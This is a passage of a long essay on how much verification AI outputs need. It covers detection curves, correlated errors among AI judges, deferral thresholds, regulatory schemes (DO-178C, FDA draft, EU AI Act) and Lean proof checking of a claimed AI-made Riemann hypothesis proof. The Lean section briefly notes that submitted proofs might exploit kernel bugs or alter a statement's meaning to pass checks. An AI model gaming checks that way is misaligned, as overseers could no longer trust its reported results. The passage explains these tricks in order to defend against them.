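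For harder material the formula is too optimistic, because some errors are beyond the reviewer however long the search lasts. A reader who does not know the tax rules will not notice a wrong tax rate on the tenth reading. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, allow for this by adding a floor to the curve. If the reviewer can never find a share $f$ of the errors, the undetected share after $s$ hours is

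$$f + (1-f)\,e^{-ks}$$

If an error would cause a loss of 100 million dollars and the other numbers are as in the table, the simple formula gives 9.2 hours of checking and a remaining expected loss of 100 dollars. But if the reviewer can never find 10 percent of the errors, the remaining expected loss is about 100,000 dollars. Another hour from the same reviewer would save less than it costs, while a different kind of check that found half of the remaining errors would save about 50,000 dollars.

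### What a second check adds

When errors and false rejections are both rare, the error rate after one check is close to $p(1-d)$, where $p$ is the error rate before the check and $d$ is the fraction of errors the check catches. With an initial error rate of 1 percent and a check that misses 10 percent of errors, the remaining rate is about 0.1 percent. The benefit of a second check depends on which errors got past the first.

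If a second check also misses 10 percent of the errors that reach it, the rate falls to 0.01 percent. But a check that misses 10 percent of all errors may miss far more of those that have already escaped another check, because they tend to be the hard ones. The general rule for two checks is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

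Two checks' miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. If the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, it lowers the rate of undetected errors from 0.1 to 0.05 percent of outputs. With a loss of 100,000 dollars per undetected error, that check saves an average of 50 dollars per output. An independent check that misses 10 percent of the remaining errors would save 90 dollars. If a second check costs 60 dollars per output, only the independent one is worth buying.

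Computer scientists tested the independence assumption long before language models. Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran each program on a million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Four programmers, for example, had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when the computer rounds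 the numbers.

AI models used as checkers overlap even more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula turns this into a number of effectively independent votes, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\phi$ the correlation:

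$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99 percent. People often disagree on these items too, so the models' errors may overlap less on questions with clear answers. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions, where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

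A second check is most useful when it works differently from the first. Two people who read the code for a payroll function may both miss that it drops half an hour of overtime, but comparing its output with last year's payslips would show the error at once.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The rules so far use one error rate for all outputs, but a model is often surer of some answers than others. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) should decline to decide. Suppose the model's best answer is right with probability $q$. Accepting it has an expected loss of $(1-q)L$. If a person who always gets it right charges $r$ dollars per case, the person should decide whenever

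$$1 - q > \frac{r}{L}$$

The threshold rule can also be applied to one case at a time. If having a person decide a case costs 4 dollars and an error costs 20, the model should decide only the cases where it is at least 80 percent sure. For a yes-or-no question, it should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is at least 0.8, answer "no" when it is at most 0.2, and pass everything else to a person.

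*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and costs that are usually unknown. The lack of exact probabilities is less serious than it sounds, because the rule only needs to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The rule fails when a model is confidently wrong, because those cases never reach a person.

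*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false. The most accurate design let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's estimate, though including the estimate made almost no difference. When people made the final decision in the confident cases, they were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they put too much weight on their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm. The AI's probabilities were accurate by design, so the result depends on the model's confidence being reliable.

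When correct outputs are rare, as when an AI generates many attempts at a research problem, a filter can save experts from reading wrong ones, but it may also reject the only correct one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore sets a low limit on false rejections and then tries to reject as many wrong solutions as possible. Its method has AI models suggest specific errors in a solution and then checks repeatedly whether each error is real, since confirming an error can be easier than finding it. On competition and research problems, experts would have had to read 46 percent fewer wrong solutions than with a filter based on voting.

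### Sharing out limited review time

An organisation with too few reviewers cannot give every output its ideal amount of checking. Bartolucci and Vivo model this by raising the price of a reviewer's hour, $c$, to include the delay it causes to everything else in the queue. Suppose two outputs should get 2.3 and 4.6 hours by the logarithmic rule, but the team has only 4.6 hours in total. Raising $c$ until the hours fit cuts about 1.15 hours from each. Outputs with low stakes get no checking.

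This is efficient for a fixed team, but it has an unpleasant effect when the work becomes riskier. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, which leads to more checking and rework. As the queue grows, the reviewers' time becomes more valuable, and the level of risk at which a draft is worth checking rises from about 11 percent to 33 percent. So people check fewer of the moderately risky drafts just when there are more of them, even though nobody is being careless.

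The best division is different when the aim is to measure something accurately instead of finding individual errors. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a company that uses AI to predict the answers to many survey questions and can afford a fixed number of real human answers to correct the predictions. If question $q$ has importance $w_q$, each human answer costs $c_q$, and $A_q$ is the variance that the AI's prediction leaves unexplained, then the number of human answers should be proportional to

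$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q\,A_q}{c_q}}$$

A question that is four times as important gets twice as many answers. The relation is a square root because averaging $n$ answers reduces the variance of the estimate in proportion to $1/n$, a much slower improvement than the exponential curve for finding errors. The company does not know $A_q$ in advance, so the method estimates it from the human answers as they arrive. For the same accuracy, the method needed up to 22.7 percent fewer human answers than an equal split in simulations, but at most 4.5 percent fewer in a real survey of 68 questions. The benefit depends on how much the questions differ, and an equal split is reasonable if they are similar.

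*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a procedure for testing cheaply whether a system's overall error rate is acceptable, for example whether it is $p_0$ or some higher value $p_1$. An AI can judge each output cheaply but with some errors, while a person gives the true verdict at a higher cost. SCALE keeps a running tally of how strongly the evidence favours one rate over the other. It assigns each output to the AI, to a person, or to the AI and then a person if the AI's report leaves enough doubt, and it stops when the evidence is strong enough. In simulations it cost up to 39 percent less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving was largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. The basic version requires knowing how often the AI judge errs in each direction, which a team can estimate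 by having people and the AI judge the same pilot sample.

### When the checker does not bear the loss

These calculations assume that the person who decides how much to check cares about the full loss, but an employee often does not. Suppose an error would cost a company $1 million, but the employee who checks the output would suffer only the equivalent of a $10,000 loss. Under the logarithmic rule, the best amount of checking is 4.6 hours for the company and none for the employee.

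*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict in more detail. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, have the AI do it and check the result, or accept the AI's result unchecked. More effort spent on checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task after finding one. The worker weighs success against their own effort. The institution gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, and it bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort, so it wants more checking than the worker chooses to do.

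In the model, the worker's best choice is nearly always to do the whole task by hand or to delegate it entirely, so a small difference in skill can move someone from careful manual work to accepting AI output unread. A better AI can also lower the quality of the work. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. A worker who is bad at finding the AI's errors might still do the task by hand. If the AI improves slightly, the same worker may delegate the task, and the success rate drops to the AI's. Both effects can occur without laziness or misplaced trust. One remedy in the model is to reward checking directly, if the institution can observe it.

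Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 completely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15 while taking about a third less time. This is consistent with AI help making the work faster and slightly less accurate, but the difference is only two X-rays, and they present it as an illustration, not a test.

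Sometimes the people who bear the loss have no say in the checking. An underpaid employee did not choose how carefully the company tested its pay function. Shared outputs create a similar problem. In a model of how people read research through AI summaries, *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) notes that everyone who uses the same summary gets the same error. Each reader may reasonably decide that an hour of checking is not worth it for them alone, even if a single check would be worth it for a thousand readers together.

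### Unknown, repeated and irreversible losses

People rarely know $p$ or $L$ exactly. The logarithmic rule still works fairly well, because it depends only on the product $pL$, and a tenfold mistake in either number changes the checking time by just 2.3 hours in the example above. But overestimating is safer than underestimating. When an error costs a million dollars and the true error rate is 1 percent, the best plan has a total expected cost of 561 dollars. A reviewer who thinks the rate is 0.1 percent stops too early, and the total rises to 1,230 dollars. A reviewer who thinks it is 10 percent checks for too long, but the total rises only to 701 dollars.

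Lijo's experiment shows that understating the error rate can make an AI reviewer check too little. When 30 percent of the briefs contained an error but the instructions put the rate at 3 percent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the instructions were accurate. Adding a warning that the stated error rate was unverified barely helped.

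Dropping a check should require evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. By the $3/n$ rule for clean test records, it takes about $3/t$ outputs, all checked and all correct, to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a threshold $t$. Lijo's main example has a threshold of 0.85 percent, which requires 352 outputs. Baudin uses a formula due to Laplace to make a rough estimate from a shorter record. After $n$ results, all correct, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is $1/(n+2)$, or about 1 percent after 100. The formula assumes that every possible error rate was equally likely at the start, which is too pessimistic for a system with a good record elsewhere.

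The loss from an error is often harder to estimate than the error rate. Baudin observes that much of the cost of a defective product is damage to the maker's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Lijo suggests calculating how large the loss could be before the AI stops being worth using. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but leads to three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if the loss from each error is equivalent to less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes of work. People who cannot estimate the loss may still know whether it is more than ten hours. Lijo applies this to an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Those who used GPT-4 after a short training finished 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

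The loss from an error includes everything that follows from accepting the output, so small losses can add up. The pay function that drops half an hour of overtime costs one employee 15 dollars in a week, which would not justify a 20-dollar check. But if it affects 200 employees every week for a year, the total is 156,000 dollars. For a piece of code, $L$ should be the loss from all its uses until someone notices the error.

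Rework can also cause losses that don't show up in the average time per task. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour. With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15 percent of tasks come back later for long corrections, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Everything behind a long correction has to wait for it, so tasks wait longer in the queue than they did before AI unless the team would be busy more than about 76 percent of the time doing the work by hand.

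The approach is weakest for losses that nobody can recover from. An expected-loss calculation treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 million dollars as equivalent to a certain loss of 10,000. A large insurer might accept that, but a company worth 50 million would not survive to average its losses over many years, and it is hard to justify the same trade when the loss is someone's life. One alternative is to set a maximum residual error rate $r$ and check until the output meets it, whatever the cost. With the exponential curve, that takes

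$$s = \frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{r}\right)$$

With an error rate of 1 percent, $k = 1$ and a maximum residual rate of one in a million, the reviewer needs 9.2 hours. But if 10 percent of the errors are ones the reviewer can never find, the residual rate cannot fall below one in a thousand, however long they spend. The remaining options are to add a different kind of check, use a more accurate system, or reduce the loss from an error, for example by trying the output first where a mistake can be undone.

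## How safety rules tie checking to consequences

Regulators have to decide how much checking is enough even for systems whose failure could kill people. They usually sort systems into levels by how much harm a failure could do, and require more checking at higher levels. Their rules are good evidence of what experienced people consider reasonable. But most of that experience is with human work, so the rules are weak evidence that the same checks are adequate for AI outputs.

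### Software levels in aviation

Developers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry body RTCA. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to meet the airworthiness regulations. Engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, and the developers must meet every objective for that level.

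| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | The aircraft cannot continue safely and land | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the result by itself |
| B (hazardous) | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C (major) | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
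| D (minor) | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | 26 | No minimum |
| E (no effect) | None | 0 | No minimum |

An objective is something the developers must support with evidence. At level D, they must mainly show that the finished program meets its overall requirements. Level C adds reviews of the detailed design and the code.

Much of the difference between level C and the levels above it is in the tests they require. Suppose a pay function adds overtime if someone worked more than 40 hours and has an hourly wage. A test with an hourly worker and 45 hours runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test where the function doesn't add overtime, such as one with an hourly worker and 38 hours. But if a bug makes the hourly wage check true for everyone, both tests still pass. Level A requires a third test, with a salaried worker and 45 hours, which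 exposes the bug.

The higher levels also require more checking by someone other than the author. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 33 objectives that require this at level A and 8 at level C, though other counts are slightly lower.

Each level has a target failure rate. The target is about one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures, one per 10 million for hazardous ones and one per 100,000 for major ones. From level C to level A, the tolerable rate falls by a factor of 10,000, while the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71. This resembles the logarithmic rule for checking time, although the number of objectives is a crude measure of work. The targets apply to whole aircraft systems, including hardware. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, so a developer who meets all 71 objectives has not shown that the program fails less than once in a billion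 hours.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate such low rates

Regulators can't simply demand a test result instead, because the testing would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. By the 3/*n* rule, showing even a rate of one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

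Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time. If the program handled ten inputs a second, it would meet the target once 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Running several versions of a program and letting them vote doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as 1 percent. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share many failures, and ruling this out for very reliable programs would take centuries of testing. For example, versions that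 each fail once in 100,000 hours might fail together once in 10 million hours. That is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not produce one joint failure.

Systems that seldom run are easier to test. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target is only 1.3 years. Many AI outputs are requested this rarely. For example, someone may ask for a single contract summary a day. But the test would involve about 400 million cases, so it saves time only if a fast automatic oracle can judge whether each answer is correct.

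Butler and Finelli see two options and like neither: relax the requirement to a rate that tests can demonstrate, or give up on demonstrating the required rate by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. DO-178C takes the second option for software. It requires a careful procedure, but nobody can prove by experiment that the procedure delivers the target rate. Confidence in it rests on engineering judgement and on the good safety record of airliners, which run human-written software. AI-written code may contain different faults, and if the same model also writes the tests, the tests may repeat the mistakes in the code.

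### When a tool can replace a reviewer

DO-178C includes a rule for deciding when automation can replace human review. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, the developers must *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that use. If people verify its output in the usual way, it needs no qualification, however unreliable it is. The FAA circular lists five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

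| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its verdict justifies skipping other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, with no other steps skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Checking tools face lower requirements than tools that write code because they can only miss a fault that is already in the aircraft, not add one. For the same reason, the requirements can rise when developers rely on a checking tool's result to drop another step.

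Under this rule, a language model may draft flight-control code without being qualified if the developers review and test the code as they would a colleague's. To use the code unverified at level A, they would have to qualify the model at TQL-1. That would be very hard, because qualification starts from a precise statement of what the tool must do, and a general-purpose language model has none.

Developers can avoid that problem by having the model write a proof along with the code and checking the proof with a proof checker. They have to qualify the checker but not the model, and a checker needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5. The FAA recognises a supplement to DO-178C on such formal methods, though people must still confirm that the specification is right. The lower requirements for checkers are based on the assumption that few errors reach them, which may not be true of AI-written code.

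### The FDA's draft framework for medicine

In DO-178C, the level depends on the harm a failure could do. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, also considers how heavily a decision relies on the AI. It applies to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. *Model risk* combines *model influence*, the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, with *decision consequence*, the harm that a wrong decision could do.

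In one of the draft's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could be fatal, so influence and consequence are both high, which makes the model risk high. In the other example, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

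Decision consequence resembles the loss $L$ in the threshold rule, and model influence resembles the chance that a wrong output leads to a wrong decision. The company addresses the model's error rate later, when it has to show that the model performs well enough for its purpose. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more documentation for high-risk models.

The medium rating for the vials is open to question, because measuring a sample would probably miss a single underfilled vial.

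The draft excludes AI that only makes work more efficient, such as a tool that helps write an FDA application, as long as the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Whether the draft covers an AI-written summary therefore depends on what an error in the summary could do, so it can cover one summary and exclude another of equal quality.

The framework is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026). In January the FDA and its European counterpart agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, 2026). In July the FDA's drug centre said it planned further guidance on AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical studies (Eglovitch, *CDER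 plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, 2026). But the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have both left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes uncertainty about how fast the agency's AI plans will now move.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. The oversight must match the system's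 risks, autonomy and context of use. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second confirmation adds little if both people look at the same blurred photograph.

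None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Article 14 therefore has no record in practice, and experiments are needed to test whether people can catch AI errors in such a role.

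### How the schemes compare

| | DO-178C | FDA draft | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | The developer's safety assessment, subject to the regulator's approval | The company, with advice from the FDA | The law defines high risk; the provider decides whether its system fits |
| What the level depends on | The effect of a failure on the aircraft | The harm from a wrong decision and the AI's part in it | The system's intended use |
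| What it requires | A procedure | Evidence of performance, suited to the use | A design that people can oversee, and competent overseers |

All three schemes grade how a system is used, not its individual outputs. The same program can need level C in one aircraft and level A in another, and under the FAA's circular, developers can't reuse level C software in a level A role without upgrading it. Grading by use keeps the rules manageable, but it doesn't show which of a thousand outputs from the same system most need checking.

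The schemes also differ from the expected-loss calculation, which calls for less checking when a system is more accurate. They set the level by harm alone, so using a better AI does not move flight-control software from level A to level B. This makes sense for catastrophic failures, because nobody can measure the error rate well enough to justify dropping a check. It is harder to defend for frequent, low-stakes outputs, because a company can measure their error rate in a week.

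### Under-classification and formal compliance

Any system of levels gives developers a reason to argue for a lower level. In DO-178C, classing a failure as minor instead of major removes 36 of the 62 objectives. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Faulty sensor data later triggered the software on two flights, which crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. The software did what its specification required, so better testing against that specification would not have helped. AI users make a similar assumption when they rate an output as low-stakes because "someone will notice" if it is wrong.

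The EU's rules give providers considerable influence over how their systems are classified. Under the 2026 amendments, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for convenience or efficiency do not count. A provider can also conclude that a system on the list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk.

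The law limits both options. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its stated purpose. A provider who decides that a listed use is not high-risk must document the reasons, register the system in a public database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. These safeguards make a false classification easier to discover, but someone at the authority still has to check the provider's classification.

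Another criticism is that developers may satisfy the rules without making the product much safer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in only some cases, so standards are unlikely to require measuring it. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

Rules can also waste effort. In STAT's *A former AI regulator, now in industry* (2026), Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the agency's draft names as a contact, blames both companies and the FDA for unnecessary hurdles. Fakhouri wants the FDA to update or withdraw much of its older software guidance because it doesn't suit current tools.

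Defenders of procedural rules can cite Butler and Finelli, because a regulator has to judge the process when no test can demonstrate the required failure rate. The FAA and the FDA also accept other methods if a developer can justify them. But this defence is strongest for very rare failures. A company that uses AI to write thousands of similar summaries can check a few hundred and estimate the error rate directly. A signed record that someone reviewed each summary is a poor substitute for that estimate.

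## What a proof checker establishes: the Riemann hypothesis case

Someone with one long proof can use a proof assistant to have a computer check every step. Estimating an error rate from a sample of other proofs doesn't help, because it gives little evidence about whether this proof has a faulty step. In November 2026, mathematicians used a proof assistant to confirm, within about a day, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could explain from beginning to end.

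### How a kernel checks a proof

A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement. It means that for any two claims *p* and *q*, if *h* is a proof of "*p* and *q*", then "*q* and *p*" holds. The rest is the proof. `h.right` is the half of *h* that proves *q*, `h.left` is the half that proves *p*, and the angle brackets combine them into a proof of "*q* and *p*".

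Lean stores the proof as a *proof object*, data that records how each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel checks this object against a fixed set of rules. One rule is that a pair proves "*q* and *p*" if its first part proves *q* and its second part proves *p*. Both hold here, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had left the halves in their old order, the first part would prove *p* where the rule requires *q*, and Lean would reject the proof.

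Authors mostly write *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "try every case", and Lean turns them into a proof object. A tactic may have bugs, but the kernel still checks whatever it produces. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) see this split between untrusted proofs and a small trusted kernel as a natural fit for AI.

The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and whether a model found it by careful reasoning or by a lucky guess. In the formula for the residual error rate, a sound kernel keeps $a$, the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, close to zero. Very few accepted proofs are then wrong, even if 99 percent of the model's attempts fail.

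Until recently, few people had the time for this kind of check. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Axioms, placeholders and the compiler

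Every proof rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, even without a method for choosing it. The third lets a mathematician treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

An author can also declare new axioms, and a false one can be used to prove anything. A more common gap is `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts instead of a proof so that people can compile unfinished work. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to find both with the command `#print axioms`. It lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier theorems it cites, and `sorry` is listed as an axiom. The tick marks in Lean's editor are not enough, because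 they appear beside a finished proof even if it cites a theorem whose proof is unfinished.

The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must work correctly for its verdict to be right. For an ordinary Lean proof, this includes the kernel and the computer that runs it. The kernel does long calculations slowly because it works from basic rules, so Lean offers a shortcut that compiles the calculation into a fast program, runs it and takes the answer as true. The trusted base then also includes the compiler and every fast routine that a library uses in place of a slower definition. If one of these routines gives a wrong answer, someone could use it to prove a false theorem. The shortcut appears in the proof's list of axioms, and separate checkers cannot check proofs that use it because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

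### Proving that a program is correct

The same method works for programs. Suppose a model writes the pay function from earlier sections so that it pays the normal rate for every hour, plus half the rate again for each hour beyond 40. For $h$ hours at rate $r$, it computes

$$\text{pay}(h, r) = r\,h + \frac{r}{2}\max(0,\; h - 40)$$

The specification looks different. It requires $r\,h$ if $h$ is at most 40, and $40\,r + \frac{3}{2}\,r\,(h-40)$ otherwise. To prove that the function meets it, one considers two cases. If $h \le 40$, the maximum is zero and the function returns $r\,h$. If $h > 40$, then

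$$r\,h + \frac{r}{2}(h-40) = 40\,r + r\,(h-40) + \frac{r}{2}(h-40) = 40\,r + \frac{3}{2}\,r\,(h-40)$$

The two cases cover every number of hours, including the 45.5 that the small test suite missed. If the function dropped fractions of an hour, no proof would exist, since 45.5 hours would be a counterexample.

This proof assumes exact arithmetic. If the real payroll system rounds to whole cents, the specification must include the rounding, and the compiler that turns the function into a running program becomes part of the trusted base. Larger programs have much longer specifications. Slides by the Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describe a project to verify the Signal messaging app's protocol and the code that implements it.

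### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to interpret the claim that a computer has checked a theorem. The occasion was OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had any. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Buzzard recommends asking four questions, especially if an AI wrote the code:

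1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Answering the first question requires a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

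Answering the second question is simple but can require a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A tool called Comparator helps with the last two questions. The user writes a *challenge* file with the statement and a `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no damage, and exports the result to a data file. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the exported theorem matches the one in the challenge and runs the proof through a kernel again. Comparing the theorems catches submitted code that changes the meaning of a word in the statement so that the theorem looks right but is easier to prove. Using several kernels helps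 with the fourth question, because a proof that exploits a bug in one will probably fail in another.

The Lean manual recommends more checking when the risk is higher. It treats the tick marks as enough for everyday work by honest authors, and recommends Comparator for high-risk uses, such as competitions with large prizes, where someone might cheat. It also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones.

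### The proof and its statement

Eight days after Buzzard's post, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, $\zeta(s)$, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part ½. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size always stays close to its expected value. The stakes are high within mathematics because thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

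Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of about 17 million lines of Lean, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no written proof. A prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation of the timing in the note. The motive doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, since a kernel would reject a faulty proof from anyone.

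The hypothesis already had a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Alpöge's main theorem uses it. In ordinary notation, it requires for every complex number $s$ that

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing each condition. Without the condition excluding −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement is false, because those zeros do not have real part ½. The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because $\zeta$ has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.98. The first formal version lacked this condition, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If Mathlib's value at 1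 had been 0, the formal statement without the condition would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Because the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference.

The release contains four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and the others extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. A person who trusts the definitions in Mathlib has to read about 20 lines to know what all five theorems claim, and can leave the other 17 million lines to the kernel.

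### The checks on the proof

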